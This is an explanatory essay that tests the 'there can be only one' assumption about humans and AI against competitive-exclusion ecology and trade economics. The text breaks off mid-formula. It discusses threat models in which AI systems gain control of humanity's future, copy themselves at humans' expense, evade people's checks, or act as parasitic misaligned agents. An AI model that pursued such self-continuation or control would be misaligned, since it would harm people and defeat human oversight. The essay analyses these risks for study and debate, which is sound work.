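# Can there be only one intelligent species? The "Highlander" assumption applied to artificial minds

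## The assumption and what it would have to show

In the 1986 film *Highlander*, immortals fight to the death over a single Prize under the rule that "there can be only one." People often assume that two intelligent species likewise cannot share a planet for long, because they need the same scarce things and one will eventually displace the other. The Highlander assumption is the general claim that only one intelligent species, or one kind of mind, can last, because all such minds compete for the same place in the world. The idea now matters in practice because people are building artificial intelligence (AI) systems that might count as a second kind of mind.

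The rule holds in the film because the screenwriters created a world where the winner takes all of the loser's power and nobody can share the Prize. Nothing guarantees that the real world works this way, so anyone who believes the assumption has to argue for it.

### From a slogan to an argument

Most of the vocabulary comes from ecology. A population's niche is the set of resources and conditions it depends on, together with its effects on them. A limiting resource is one whose shortage slows the population's growth. For desert plants, this is usually water. They need sunlight just as much, but it is plentiful, so they rarely compete for it.

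A situation is zero-sum when one side's gain is exactly the other's loss. Scarcity alone does not make a situation zero-sum. On an evening when the grid is at full capacity, electricity is close to zero-sum, because a kilowatt-hour that goes to a data centre cannot heat a house. Over ten years, though, new power stations can give both users more.

The last term, singleton, is used in the debate about AI and world politics to mean a single decision-making agency, such as a government or a machine, that rules the world with no effective rival. That agency could rule a world full of different minds, so an argument that power will concentrate does not establish that only one species will survive.

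A question on a speculative-science forum, *Can multiple intelligent species coexist?*, contains the intuition in plain form. The asker worries that early *Homo sapiens* exterminated its intelligent relatives, and that when two species meet, the technologically weaker one may die out or end up "not unlike zoo animals". The asker also invokes competitive exclusion, the displacement of one competitor by another that depends on the same limiting resource, and suggests that all intelligent species may occupy the same broad niche. Hostility and unequal technology can finish off a species that shares no niche with its destroyer. The Highlander assumption therefore rests on the point about exclusion, and for AI the reasoning runs like this:

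1. All intelligent agents occupy one niche.
2. The resources of that niche are scarce.
3. The better competitor takes all of them, and not merely a larger share.
4. Artificial minds are agents of this kind.

If all four premises hold, humans and AI cannot both last, and neither can two rival kinds of AI.

To establish that all intelligent beings share a single niche, a believer would have to show that intelligence itself determines what a being needs to live, which is not obvious. Humans need food, breathable air and a narrow range of temperatures, while an AI system needs chips, electricity and cooling. Both need land, energy and water, and this overlap matters most if it includes whatever limits each side's growth. The scarcity would also have to last, since a shortage that ends when a new power station opens would not permanently displace anyone. Finally, a believer would need a separate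 argument that the better competitor takes everything, since that happens in a race but seldom among bakeries in the same town.

The roboticist Hans Moravec made one such argument in his book *Robot*, which Joy (2000) quoted at length in *Why the future doesn't need us*. Moravec began with South America, where placental mammals from the north displaced almost all the marsupials after the isthmus of Panama rose. He thought robots would do the same to people in a completely free market. Robot industries would bid against each other for matter, energy and space, raising prices until humans could no longer afford to live. Moravec did not think this had to happen soon, because governments could tax robot labour to support people "in high style", perhaps for a long while.

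The robots in this story don't need to be hostile to anyone. The story also has no single winner, at least at this stage, because the robot firms are still competing with each other when the humans drop out.

Writers also disagree about whether artificial minds are the right kind of agent. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor object to treating AI as something like a separate species. They see it as a tool, like electricity or the internet, that people can and should keep under control. Human Progress' *Will Humanity Be Subjugated by Superintelligent AIs?* suggests more narrowly that a very intelligent machine might have no wish to dominate, or no wishes at all, because natural selection shaped humans and gorillas but not AI.

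One reply is that selection may already be at work. Lo and Zhao (2026), in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, point out that AI systems replicate through deployment, vary through training and compete for computing power. Behaviour that leads to more copies becomes more common, even if no system wants offspring. That answers the worry about missing motives, but only partly answers the claim that AI is a tool. As long as people decide which systems to copy, selection largely favours what people like, as it did with dogs and wheat.

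### Two contests and four outcomes

"There can be only one" conflates the contest between humans and AI with the contest among AI systems, and its premises are not equally plausible in both. Two AI systems can run on the same chips in the same data centre, so their needs overlap almost completely, far more than either system's needs overlap with a person's. On resources alone, then, the assumption looks more plausible among AI systems than between AI and humans.

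Whether a conflict involving AI agents is a conflict between species depends partly on the agents' goals. *Ten Principles of AI Agent Economics* (2025) describes AI agents that act for their users, for instance by competing for tickets to a popular event. Such a conflict is between the users. The paper describes humans and AI as two distinct species trying to coexist only when it assumes that AI agents are driven by their own survival.

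Whether one AI would displace all the others is a separate question from whether AI would displace humanity. A single AI could displace every rival system and leave humanity in place, or many AI systems could coexist peacefully and still displace humanity, much as in Moravec's market.

There are also at least four ways for an encounter between two kinds of mind to end:

- The weaker kind dies out.
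- The weaker kind survives without power, and the stronger one decides how many of its members live, and where.
- Both kinds last, and each recovers when it becomes rare. Ecologists call this stable coexistence.
- The two merge, and no separate loser remains.

Under the Highlander assumption, only a merger can prevent extinction. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, reasoned this way in a 2017 blog post quoted in the Foundation for American Innovation's *The Merge We're Not Ready For* (2026). He wrote that if two species both want to be dominant and only one can be, they will have conflict, so a merger is "probably our best-case scenario". This argument depends heavily on what the species are competing for. Two species can divide resources such as land or electricity. Only one can be dominant, by definition, but the other may still have plenty to live on.

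If humans survived but lost power, the assumption would be refuted, since two kinds of mind would be alive, but few people would call that a good result. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) notes that philosophers have used "existential risk" to cover permanent collapse and unrecoverable dystopia as well as extinction, although the public debate is mostly about extinction. Someone can therefore reject the Highlander assumption and still expect a catastrophe.

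Lasting coexistence also differs from harmony. *A Co-Evolutionary Theory of Human-AI Coexistence* (2026) models it as mutualism, a relation that benefits both species, and treats that relation as dependent on incentives, feedback and governance. Partners in a mutualism can still come into conflict, and the relation can break down if the incentives change.

### The second-species argument

The best-known argument for fearing AI as a rival species is easy to confuse with the Highlander assumption but does not use it. Ngo (2020), in *AGI safety from first principles*, named this argument the "second species" argument. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can handle as wide a range of tasks as people can.) Humans control the world more than any other species does because intelligence lets them coordinate large societies and build advanced technology. If AI systems become better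 at those tasks and do not want to obey, humanity might become only the second most powerful "species" on Earth.

Ngo defends four claims:

1. People will build AI much more intelligent than humans.
2. Those systems will be autonomous agents with large-scale goals.
3. Those goals will conflict with human ones.
4. The systems will therefore gain control of humanity's future.

Ngo treats each claim as conditional on the ones before it, and is most confident that the intelligence will come and least confident that it will take the form of agents with large-scale goals. Ngo also acknowledges that the reasoning about goals may rely too much on human psychology. People succeeded through both intelligence and a relentless drive to survive, and nobody knows whether AI will have anything like that drive.

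Carlsmith (2024), in the opening essay of the series *Otherness and control in the age of AGI*, reduces the argument to the premise that AGIs would be like a second advanced species, more powerful than humans, and the conclusion that this is scary. Carlsmith calls this "very far from airtight logic", not least because humans get to build the AGIs. Carlsmith also regrets how much the story of conflict leaves out, including the possibility that a new kind of mind might be a fellow creature as well as a tool or a competitor.

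The usual illustration is the gorilla. Nick Bostrom writes in *Superintelligence* (2014) that the fate of humans would come to depend on a machine superintelligence, just as the fate of gorillas now depends more on humans than on gorillas. The computer scientist Stuart Russell calls this the gorilla problem. In *If We Succeed* (2022), he describes the difficulty as retaining power, forever, over entities far more powerful than ourselves, and defines power as the ability to achieve one's objectives regardless of the objectives and actions of others.

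That definition does not mention a niche. Humans reduced the gorilla's range because they wanted timber and farmland, not because they competed with it for wild celery in the mountain forests of central Africa. Where the two species' wants conflicted, humans prevailed. The second-species argument needs a gap in power and some conflict between goals. It does not need a shared way of life, lasting scarcity of everything, or a winner who takes all. So it can hold even if the Highlander assumption is false and both species survive, as humans and gorillas have so far.

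AI Impacts' *Second species argument for AI x-risk* (2024) lists several weaknesses in the argument. One is that elephants are much more intelligent than moths but do not seem to dominate them. Elephants and moths hardly ever want the same thing, though, so the example mainly shows that a gap in ability means little without a clash of interests. A more serious objection is that human dominance may come from culture, the knowledge that people pass on, and not from individual intelligence. This objection would be stronger if AI had to build a culture from nothing, but present systems learn from the written record of human culture.

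The forum essay *What would power seeking misaligned AGI actually do* raises the further objection that agents with conflicting goals, both across species and among human groups, have often settled into equilibria short of catastrophe. How reassuring this is depends on what counts as catastrophe. Gorillas have coexisted successfully with humans if catastrophe means extinction, but not if it includes losing control of their own future.

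### Extinction without rivalry

In 2023, Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues directly challenged the Highlander assumption in *The Illusion of AI's Existential Risk*, published in the magazine *Noema*. They deny that more intelligent species naturally wipe out less intelligent ones, and argue that extinctions do not come from a battle for dominance between two species. In the Late Devonian period, spreading plants changed the atmosphere and helped to kill off three-quarters of all species, many of which were presumably more intelligent than plants.

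They argue that when one species does end another, it does so by competing for resources, by hunting or over-consumption, or by altering the climate or the other's niche. They find that AI does none of these on its own account. Humans supply its energy, chips and networks, and it could not maintain itself without them, so mutualism is far more likely than competition. They concede that if mining, shipping, power generation and chip-making all ran without people, a superintelligent AI might decide that humans were superfluous. But they think such an economy is a long way off, and that people would have a chance to intervene at each major step toward it.

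This is a strong criticism of the Highlander assumption but much weaker as reassurance, as the Devonian example shows. The plants were not rivals of the animals they killed. They changed the air, and the deaths were a side effect. Similarly, people have brought rhinos close to extinction because they wanted the horns, not because they wanted to live as rhinos do. If extinction does not require a contest, a species is not safe just because there is no contest. The fact that unintelligent species have caused extinctions also does not show that great intelligence is harmless.

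Machines do depend on people for now, but governments and companies have military and commercial reasons to pass the checkpoints and hand infrastructure over to machines. People could also remain necessary for decades and lose control of events in the meantime. In 1863 the writer Samuel Butler hoped that machines would treat us kindly because they would depend on us as we depend on "the lower animals". Human dependence on cattle has kept cattle numerous but has not given them any say in how they are treated.

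Lo and Zhao turned Butler's hope into a mathematical model. Each AI instance in the model either spends some of its resources on serving humans, which they call alignment, or spends them all on copying itself. AI's dependence on humans does not by itself favour the instances that help, because if helpful AI makes humanity richer, every AI lineage (a family of instances that share the same underlying model) benefits, including those that contributed nothing.

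Shared failures can favour helpful lineages over selfish ones. Instances of one lineage run on common software and hardware, so one fault can take down many at once, and people may choose to restart the helpful ones first. As an invented example, suppose a selfish lineage triples in every ordinary period but keeps only 1 per cent of its instances after a failure, while a helpful one doubles but keeps half. If every fifth period brings a failure, the selfish lineage ends each cycle at 81 per cent of its starting size (3 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 0.01), while the helpful one ends at eight times its starting size (2 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 0.5). Helping people works as insurance against such failures, and in the model, selection can favour a mixture of helpful and self-directed behaviour within a lineage.

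When people offer only to restart failed systems, helpfulness in the model depends on two thresholds. If people are too inaccurate at telling helpful systems from selfish ones, selection favours no helpfulness, even among AI systems that cannot repair themselves. If AI systems can repair themselves well enough relative to what people can do for them, helpfulness disappears even when human judgement is perfect.

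Both conditions can weaken over time. AI lineages may gain by putting resources into their own repair. People may stop checking which systems deserve help, because checking takes effort and everyone shares the benefit. Even if some helpfulness survives, it may be too little to keep the human population from declining.

These results describe a simplified world with two kinds of behaviour and do not give the probability of any outcome. They do show that AI's dependence on us is not enough to make mutualism the likely result, contrary to what Richards and colleagues supposed. But if AI lineages in the model cannot restore themselves at all, a shrinking human population leaves them exposed to the next failure, so their numbers and harmful influence fall. Under those assumptions, AI cannot drive the human population to zero, even when it is not helpful enough for that population to grow.

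## Ecological theory: when competitors exclude each other and when they coexist

The Highlander argument holds only if the better competitor takes all of a shared resource, not just a larger share. For about a century, ecologists have studied when this happens. Their best-known experiments used organisms with no brains, so the results don't depend on malice or strategy.

### Two outcomes in a test tube

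In *The Struggle for Existence* (1934), the Moscow biologist G. F. Gause described keeping two species of *Paramecium*, a single-celled animal that eats bacteria, in small glass tubes. He put 20 *P. aurelia* and 20 of the larger *P. caudatum* into each tube. Each day he gave them a fresh, measured supply of bacteria, took out a tenth of the liquid, counted the animals in it and threw it away.

When Gause kept either species alone, its numbers rose and then levelled off. Doubling the supply of bacteria roughly doubled that level, so food was the limiting resource. When he kept the two species together, both populations grew for the first few days. Once they were eating all the food, *P. caudatum* declined and *P. aurelia* replaced it. Gause reports that under these conditions one species always displaced the other entirely, although neither attacks the other.

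His measurements show how it happened. Counted by volume, a tube could support 105 units of *P. aurelia* or 64 units of *P. caudatum*, so a unit of *P. caudatum* needed 1.64 times as much food. On the fifth day, a mixed tube held about 65 units of *P. aurelia* and 25 of *P. caudatum*, which together needed as much food as 106 units of *P. aurelia* (65 + 25 × 1.64), almost exactly the limit. From then on, one species could increase only if the other decreased. Each daily removal made a little room, and *P. aurelia* took more than its share because it multiplied faster.

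In the first days, however, *P. caudatum* grew better with its competitor than without it. Gause attributed this to a better balance between the number of animals and the density of the bacteria. The benefit disappeared as food ran short. *P. aurelia* grew slightly worse with its competitor than alone. A population can therefore benefit from a competitor while resources are plentiful and still lose out to it later. This is a reason to be cautious about treating the benefits people get from AI systems now as evidence about the long run.

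The winner also depended on whether conditions favored fast breeding or tolerance of waste. Waste from the bacteria in these tubes held *P. caudatum* back. Without those bacteria, *P. caudatum* bred faster, while *P. aurelia* coped better with the waste that the animals themselves produced.

In *The Principles of Biocoenology* (1936), Gause described a different pair, *P. aurelia* and *P. bursaria*, that coexisted on a mixed diet. *P. aurelia* was better at eating the bacteria floating near the top, and *P. bursaria* was better at eating the yeast that settled on the bottom, though both could live anywhere in the tube. The two species reached a stable mixture and usually returned to it after a disturbance. But if *P. bursaria* became too numerous, its waste kept *P. aurelia* from recovering. A textbook summary, Macmillan's *Competitive Exclusion or Coexistence?*, shows that *P. caudatum*,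 which died out in the earlier tubes, also coexisted with *P. bursaria*, so its survival depended on what its competitor ate.

Later experiments helped explain why *P. bursaria* coexists so readily with competitors. It carries green algae inside its body, which can supply it with sugars, a source of food its competitors don't share. *Ingredients for protist coexistence* tested *P. bursaria* with and without its algae against two other bacteria-eating species. The competitors coexisted when *P. bursaria* had its algae, but one excluded the other when it had lost them.

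### Hardin's four words

The ecologist Garrett Hardin (1960), in *The Competitive Exclusion Principle*, reduced the idea to four words: "Complete competitors cannot coexist". He chose ambiguous words deliberately, as a reminder that ecologists did not yet know the exact limits of the principle. Spelled out, it has three conditions:

- The two populations do not interbreed, and they occupy precisely the same niche.
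- They live in the same territory.
- One of them multiplies at least slightly faster than the other.

If all three conditions hold, the slower population eventually dies out. Hardin thought the last was always met in practice, because no two things in the real world are exactly equal.

He illustrated this with an imaginary bank that has two depositors, one earning 2 per cent interest and the other 2.01 per cent. Whenever their combined savings reach two million dollars, the bank takes one million, in proportion to what each holds. The second depositor eventually has everything, but if they started with equal deposits, it would take about 47,000 years for the second to hold even 99 per cent of the money.

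Hardin admitted that no experiment could refute the principle by itself. If two similar species coexist, a believer can always say they must differ in some way nobody has noticed yet. He compared the principle to Newton's first law, which describes a body that no force acts on, although gravity acts on every body. He thought scientists test whole systems of theory, not single laws. A reply in the same journal, *Competitive Exclusion* (1960), found little justification for the principle as usually formulated and warned that such a "trite maxim" could lead people to neglect important evidence. Simha (2022) adds that Hardin justified the principle partly with the conventional economics of his time, so citing it in economic arguments about AI does not give them independent support.

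The competitive exclusion principle supports the Highlander assumption less than its wording suggests. It applies only to complete competitors, which people and AI systems plainly are not, since people need food and AI systems run on electricity. Coexistence depends on whether competitors differ enough, and ecologists use equations to work out how much is enough.

### The test of growing from rarity

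The standard equations are named after Alfred Lotka and Vito Volterra, who worked on them in the 1920s and 1930s. For two species with populations N₁ and N₂ they are:

dN₁/dt = r₁N₁ × (1 − (N₁ + αN₂)/K₁)

dN₂/dt = r₂N₂ × (1 − (N₂ + βN₁)/K₂)

The left-hand side is the speed at which each population changes. The growth rate r is how fast a species multiplies when it has plenty of room. The carrying capacity K is the number of individuals the environment can support when the species lives alone. The coefficient α is the effect of one member of species 2 on species 1. If α is 0.5, each member of species 2 takes up half as much room as a member of species 1. Likewise, β is the effect of one member of species 1 on species 2.

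To find out whether species 2 can last, suppose that it has almost vanished and species 1 has filled the environment. Then N₂ is close to zero and N₁ equals K₁. The bracket in the second equation becomes 1 − βK₁/K₂, which is positive only if βK₁ is smaller than K₂. So species 2 recovers from rarity if β < K₂/K₁. By the same reasoning, species 1 recovers if α < K₁/K₂. As Karev and Berezovskaya (2018), in *Struggle for Existence*, set out, there are four possible results:

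| Can species 1 grow when rare? | Can species 2 grow when rare? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Both persist |
| Yes | No | Species 1 excludes species 2 |
| No | Yes | Species 2 excludes species 1 |
| No | No | The species with a sufficient head start excludes the other |

Karev and Berezovskaya connect the last row to the ecologist Thomas Park's long series of experiments on flour beetles. One of Park's two species always died out, but not always the same one.

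Now take carrying capacities of 1,000 and 800, with α at 0.5 and β at 0.6. A full population of species 1 takes up 600 of the 800 places available to species 2 (0.6 × 1,000), so species 2 can grow when rare. A full population of species 2 takes up 400 of the 1,000 places available to species 1, so species 1 can too. Both persist, and setting the two brackets to zero gives their final numbers:

N₁ = (K₁ − αK₂)/(1 − αβ) = 600/0.7, or about 857

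N₂ = (K₂ − βK₁)/(1 − αβ) = 200/0.7, or about 286

If the first carrying capacity rises to 10,000 and nothing else changes, a full population of species 1 takes up 6,000 places, but species 2 has only 800. Species 2 dies out, even though the two niches overlap no more than before. It could survive only if β fell below 0.08 (800/10,000).

This is the theory's most important result for very unequal minds. The Highlander assumption can hold even if the niches of AI and humans only partly overlap, provided AI becomes sufficiently numerous or powerful. Every tenfold increase in AI's capacity cuts the overlap that humans can tolerate to a tenth.

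The result depends on why the capacity rose. The example assumes that each member of species 1 still takes as much from species 2 as before. If AI systems became ten times as numerous only because each one needed a tenth of the electricity, β would fall to 0.06, a full population would again take up 600 places, and species 2 would keep its 286 members. The stronger side threatens the weaker through its total use of shared resources, which neither numbers nor intelligence alone determines.

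The test does not include growth rates, and Karev and Berezovskaya use this against Hardin's third condition. They take two species that are identical except that one grows twice as fast. In the equations both survive, because growth stops when the space is full. But if something keeps removing members of both species, as Gause did every day and as Hardin's bank did with its confiscations, the faster-growing species fills more of the freed space each time. So a small advantage in speed leads to exclusion only where there is continuing turnover. AI has a lot of turnover, since chips wear out and companies retire old models.

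### Living on less

The numbers α and β measure how strongly two species compete, but not what they compete for. In the early 1980s the American ecologist David Tilman added the resource to the theory. Suppose each member of a species produces offspring at a rate aR, where R is the amount of the resource still unused, and dies at a rate d. The population holds steady when aR = d, or R = d/a. Tilman called this level R*, and it is the lowest at which the species can persist.

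If one species has an R* of 3 and another an R* of 5, the first keeps growing until only 3 units of the resource are left unused, and the second starves. With a single limiting resource, the species that can survive on the least of it wins, even if it isn't the largest or the most intelligent. Intelligence helps only so far as it lowers R*. In Moravec's robot market, people are excluded through prices, because robot firms can still pay for energy and land when these have become too expensive for people.

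Two species can coexist on two limiting resources if each has the lower R* for one of them and uses relatively more of the resource that limits it most. For example, one kind of alga may be short of nitrogen while another is short of phosphorus. Experiments on plankton have often confirmed Tilman's rule. Fewer experiments have tested it on larger organisms, partly because it is hard to make only one resource scarce for them.

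In *Overcome Competitive Exclusion in Ecosystems*, Wang and Liu (2019) explain the classical proof that the number of coexisting consumer species cannot exceed the number of resources. If two species live on one resource, each population holds steady only at a particular level of that resource. The resource can be at only one level at a time, so unless the two species' levels are exactly equal, at least one population is changing. The proof assumes that populations settle to constant sizes and that a species' growth depends only on how much of the resource there is.

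### How much difference is enough

Peter Chesson, another American ecologist, put the condition for coexistence in a more general form. Two things about the competitors matter. Niche overlap, written ρ, runs from 0 (they share nothing) to 1 (they share everything). The ratio of their competitive abilities, written κ₁/κ₂, shows how much better one of them would do if their niches were identical. They coexist if

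ρ < κ₁/κ₂ < 1/ρ

Both species survive only if the difference between their niches outweighs the difference in their ability. For the Lotka–Volterra equations, the overlap ρ is √(αβ) and the ability ratio is (K₁/K₂) × √(β/α). In the first example above, the overlap is 0.55, so the ability ratio must lie between 0.55 and 1.83. It is 1.37, so both species survive. Raising K₁ to 10,000 raises the ratio to 13.7, far outside the range. If one kind of mind is a hundred times better as a competitor, the two can coexist only if their overlap is below 1 per cent.

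There are therefore two ways to protect a weaker competitor. One is to reduce the gap in ability, for instance by taxing machines. The other is to reduce the overlap, for instance by setting aside farmland that only people may use. If the overlap is complete, both sides can stay only if they are exactly equal, so a fixed handicap on the stronger side usually either slows the displacement or reverses it.

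By contrast, a handicap that grows as one side gains ground helps whichever side is rare. Ecologists call this frequency dependence. For example, some predators concentrate on the most common prey, which gives rare species some relief. People deliberately do something similar when they strengthen an animal's legal protection as its numbers fall. The AI researcher Beren Millidge has applied the idea to competition among AI systems.

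Frequency dependence can also put a rare species at a disadvantage. A species may need a minimum number of members to find mates or defend itself. It could then last at high numbers but never recover from low ones, so a population that is safe for the moment can still fail the test of growing from rarity.

Ecologists have assumed stable coexistence more often than they have tested it. Two species found side by side may not be coexisting stably, because one of them may be disappearing slowly. In 2010 Adam Siepielski and Mark McPeek reviewed 323 papers on coexistence and counted only ten that tested it adequately. Seven of these checked whether a species' population could grow when it was rare, and three showed some other sign that species do worse as they become common.

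### The paradox of the plankton

Floating algae in the sea seem to contradict competitive exclusion. In *The Paradox of the Plankton*, the zoologist G. E. Hutchinson (1961) asked how so many species of them can coexist in fairly uniform water when they all need much the same things. Nutrients are very scarce in summer, so competition should be severe and one species should exclude the others. Yet Karev and Berezovskaya note that more than 30 species often share even a small parcel of water.

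Hutchinson pointed out that the principle follows mathematically from its assumptions, so wherever it fails, at least one assumption must be wrong. Most critics doubted that nature ever reaches equilibrium. If one species competes best in June and another in August, neither may have time to exclude the other.

There is no shortage of other explanations. Kalmykov and Kalmykov (2012), in *A mechanistic verification of the competitive exclusion principle*, mention at least 120. They also quote a list by the ecologist Michael Palmer of what exclusion requires:

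- enough time
- conditions that do not change
- a place that is the same throughout
- a single resource that limits growth
- no special advantage for rare species
- an opportunity to compete
- no immigration

Palmer added that the more these conditions fail, the more species can coexist. Very few places on Earth meet all seven, so the principle can be sound and still rarely apply in nature.

In some models, competitors can coexist even under harsh conditions. Kalmykov and Kalmykov simulated two plant species with the same needs on a grid of hexagonal cells, where one species won every direct contest for a cell. Each plant could send offspring into at most a third of the neighbouring cells. This left gaps through which the weaker species could spread, and the two could persist indefinitely in equal numbers. But their coexistence depended on where the first plants stood, and it disappeared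 whenever the grid had an odd number of cells along each side.

Wang and Liu found a more robust way for competitors to coexist. In their model, two hunters of the same species may chase the same prey. As a species becomes common, its members get in each other's way more often, so its growth depends on its own numbers as well as on the food supply. This breaks an assumption of the classical proof, and two species can then coexist steadily on one resource. But in the examples they simulated, the two species' death rates differed by only 1 to 8 per cent. Humans and a far more capable AI might differ by much more.

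The plankton show that many competitors can share a few resources for a very long time, but this is only limited reassurance about advanced AI. The plankton species are similar in ability, and none can deliberately make the sea more uniform or keep the conditions that suit it, whereas an advanced AI might be able to do both.

### Whether the theory applies to artificial minds

Gause found the limiting resource by doubling it and seeing whether the population doubled. The same test, as a thought experiment, suggests that different resources limit the numbers of people and AI systems today. More chips and electricity would allow more AI systems to run, but more electricity would not produce many more people, and birth rates in rich countries are low even though food is plentiful. Competition from AI may well raise people's bills or lower their wages, but for now it probably has little effect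 on the number of people.

Today's small overlap could grow. Gause warned that his equations hold only while the same factor limits growth. If an AI industry grew until it used much of the world's farmland or sunlight, food would again become a limiting resource for people, and β would jump from near zero to a large value. The overlap's current size is therefore weak evidence about that later period.

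General intelligence also weakens one of the usual reasons for coexistence. Species specialise because they face trade-offs. A beak that cracks large seeds is clumsy with small ones, and *P. aurelia* could not redesign itself to eat yeast as well as *P. bursaria* does. An AI that can learn any job and design new machines may not have such a fixed niche, so people cannot count on keeping the work they now do better. Some trade-offs remain, because an hour of computing spent on one task is not available for another, and a small specialised system is often cheaper to run than a large general one. These trade-offs could lead AI systems to specialise, although a single developer could supply all the specialists.

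A wide niche could also let machines work where few people live, such as in deserts, on the seabed or in orbit. Expansion there would raise AI's carrying capacity but add little pressure on people, as long as it used nothing that people need. Hardin's condition that competitors share a territory would then be only partly met.

The equations also assume that populations grow by reproduction, but an owner with enough free chips can turn one copy of an AI system into a million in a day and switch them all off the next. The stock of chips, data centres and power stations grows gradually. It can behave like a breeding population if owners keep reinvesting what their systems earn, so computing capacity is a better measure of N than the number of copies. But unlike the growth of bacteria-eating animals in a tube, its growth also depends on how much governments and companies decide to build.

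Humans and AIs also differ in whether they can recover from extinction. Someone can store an AI model as a file and run it again years later, much as seeds survive in the soil through a drought, but people cannot come back this way. Even if an ecological model gave both the same chance of being displaced, only the human loss would be permanent.

The theory fits better among AI systems. Hardin quotes Charles Darwin's view that each new variety will "press hardest on its nearest kindred". One of Darwin's examples was cattle in Yorkshire, where farmers replaced the old black cattle with longhorns and then replaced the longhorns with shorthorns. Similarly, a new version of an AI model tends to replace the previous version in the same product, because both need the same chips and serve the same customers.

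Identical copies use exactly the same resources, so they are each other's closest competitors for them. Neither has an advantage, so the theory predicts no steady displacement, only chance changes in which copies remain. Whether they behave as rivals also depends on their goals, which the equations don't include. If two copies each want to keep themselves running, they are in conflict over the last free chip, but if both want to find a vaccine, they can let either one use the chip.

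Copies of an AI that start with a common goal could become rivals if further training changed the goals of some of them. Cancer is a similar case. The cells of a human body are genetically almost identical, share one blood supply and normally cooperate, but cancer begins when changes in some cells make them multiply at the expense of the rest.

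## Economic theory: trade between unequal minds under scarcity

The animals in Gause's tubes affected each other only by eating the same food and fouling the same water. People and AI systems can also trade, which can make a weaker competitor useful to a stronger one. Economists have known since David Ricardo wrote about trade between countries in 1817 that this can be true even when one side is better at everything. If this reasoning applies to AI, it undermines the premise that the better competitor takes all the resources.

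### Trading with someone who is better at everything

Suppose that in an hour an AI system can produce 12 engineering designs or teach 6 lessons, and a person can produce 1 design or teach 3 lessons. The AI is 12 times as fast as the person at design but only twice as fast at teaching.

A lesson takes the AI ten minutes, in which it could have produced two designs. The same lesson takes the person twenty minutes, but they could have produced only a third of a design in that time, so they give up less by teaching. Economists call this a comparative advantage, which means being able to produce something while giving up less of other goods than a trading partner would.

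Suppose the two agree to swap lessons for designs, one for one, and the AI's owner wants six lessons. The AI would need an hour to teach them, but it can produce six designs in half an hour and trade those for the person's lessons, saving half an hour. The person teaches for two hours and receives six designs that would have taken six hours to produce. Both sides would gain at any rate between a third of a design and two designs per lesson.

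### What the theorem leaves out

The theorem compares trading with not trading, but doesn't establish how much either side ends up with. If the AI becomes a hundred times faster at both jobs, it still gives up two designs for each lesson it teaches, so the person can still get up to two designs for a lesson. But designs are now so easy to make that two of them may buy hardly any food.

The theorem also assumes that both sides survive and keep what they own. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), disputed both assumptions in 2024, in MIRI's *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*. He accepts the arithmetic, and illustrates it with two countries that make hot dogs and buns. Trade cuts the work needed for the same meals from 26 hours to 25 in the stronger country and from 50 to 45 in the weaker one. But he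 points out that Europeans did not always gain most by trading with Native Americans and leaving them their land, because the land could be worth more to the Europeans than anything its owners' labour could produce.

In the lessons example, trade saves the AI half an hour. If the AI could seize the person's electricity supply and run for an extra day, it would gain more than it does from trade. Comparative advantage does not rule out such a seizure, though property rights might prevent it.

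Even willing trade benefits people only if they get what they pay for. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) describes a threshold in how closely AI agents' goals match those of the people who use them. Above this threshold, each extra agent makes the economy richer, but below it, each one diverts more money and computing power than it returns in output that people can verify, which the paper calls parasitism. Companies may continue to deploy such agents because each company keeps the profit from its own agents, while everyone shares the cost of poor checking.

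### A wage below the price of food

An employer who can have an AI do a job for $10 has no reason to pay a person $11 for the same work, so the AI's price sets a ceiling on the wage. *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (2026) models firms as paying either the AI's price or the human wage, whichever is lower, for work that AI can take over.

In this invented example, the cost of using an AI to do an hour of human work falls to a quarter of its previous level each year. Food and rent become 10 per cent more expensive each year because the owners of AI systems want the land and energy used to provide food and housing.

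| | Now | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's cost for an hour's worth of human work | $40 | $10 | $2.50 |
| Most a person can earn in eight hours | $320 | $80 | $20 |
| Food and rent for a day | $30 | $33 | $36 |

After two years the person still has a comparative advantage in something, and employers will still pay up to $2.50 an hour for it, so the person has a job but cannot live on it. *Why I'm worried about job loss* argues more generally that comparative advantage is compatible with a collapse in wages and with very few jobs.

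Some actual prices are falling faster than in the example. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* reports that since 2023 the cost of a given level of AI performance has fallen about 13-fold a year, measured on tests in mathematics, science and games of skill. Those tests are much narrower than most jobs, so the ceiling on a nurse's or plumber's wage is not falling nearly that fast.

### The case that computing power will stay scarce

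In *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, the economics writer Noah Smith (2024) grants that AI may become better than people at every task, but he thinks the ceiling could remain high. He compares AI to a venture capitalist who types faster than his secretary but still employs one, because his time is worth more spent on deals. AI's computing power is limited in the same way as the investor's time, and people don't need any of it to do their work.

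In Smith's main example, an AI could use a certain amount of computing power to provide either a one-hour doctor's appointment worth $1,000 or electrical engineering worth $2,000. A human doctor's appointment is worth $200. Using the computing power for the appointment would mean giving up $2,000 to get $1,000, so the AI should do the engineering and the human should see the patient, even though the AI's appointment is worth five times as much.

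Smith argues that the best uses of computing power will become more valuable even if computing becomes incredibly cheap, as technologists often say it will. On this argument, cheaper computing makes society richer, and a richer society wants more from AI. As long as somebody has to choose where to use computing power, using it in one place means giving up something elsewhere.

Computing power is currently scarce. Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that the chips shipped through 2027 could run 33 million to 171 million of the most advanced AI agents at once, far fewer than the billions of people who work. But the same chips could run billions of agents using efficient open models.

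The doctor's position also depends on there being enough $2,000 engineering work to use all the computing power. As AI does more engineering, the next project is likely to be worth less. Once it is worth less than $1,000, the next chip should go to medicine. In *We Won't be Missed* (2025), the Yale economist Restrepo works out where this leads if computing power keeps growing, and compares AI to a very large country that trades with a small one. The large country makes both goods instead of specialising, and its costs set the price.

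In Restrepo's model, AI eventually does at least part of every kind of work that is essential to growth, such as producing energy or advancing science. People may keep some other work entirely to themselves, perhaps in hospitality or the arts. In both cases, a worker's long-run wage cannot exceed

A × CEU

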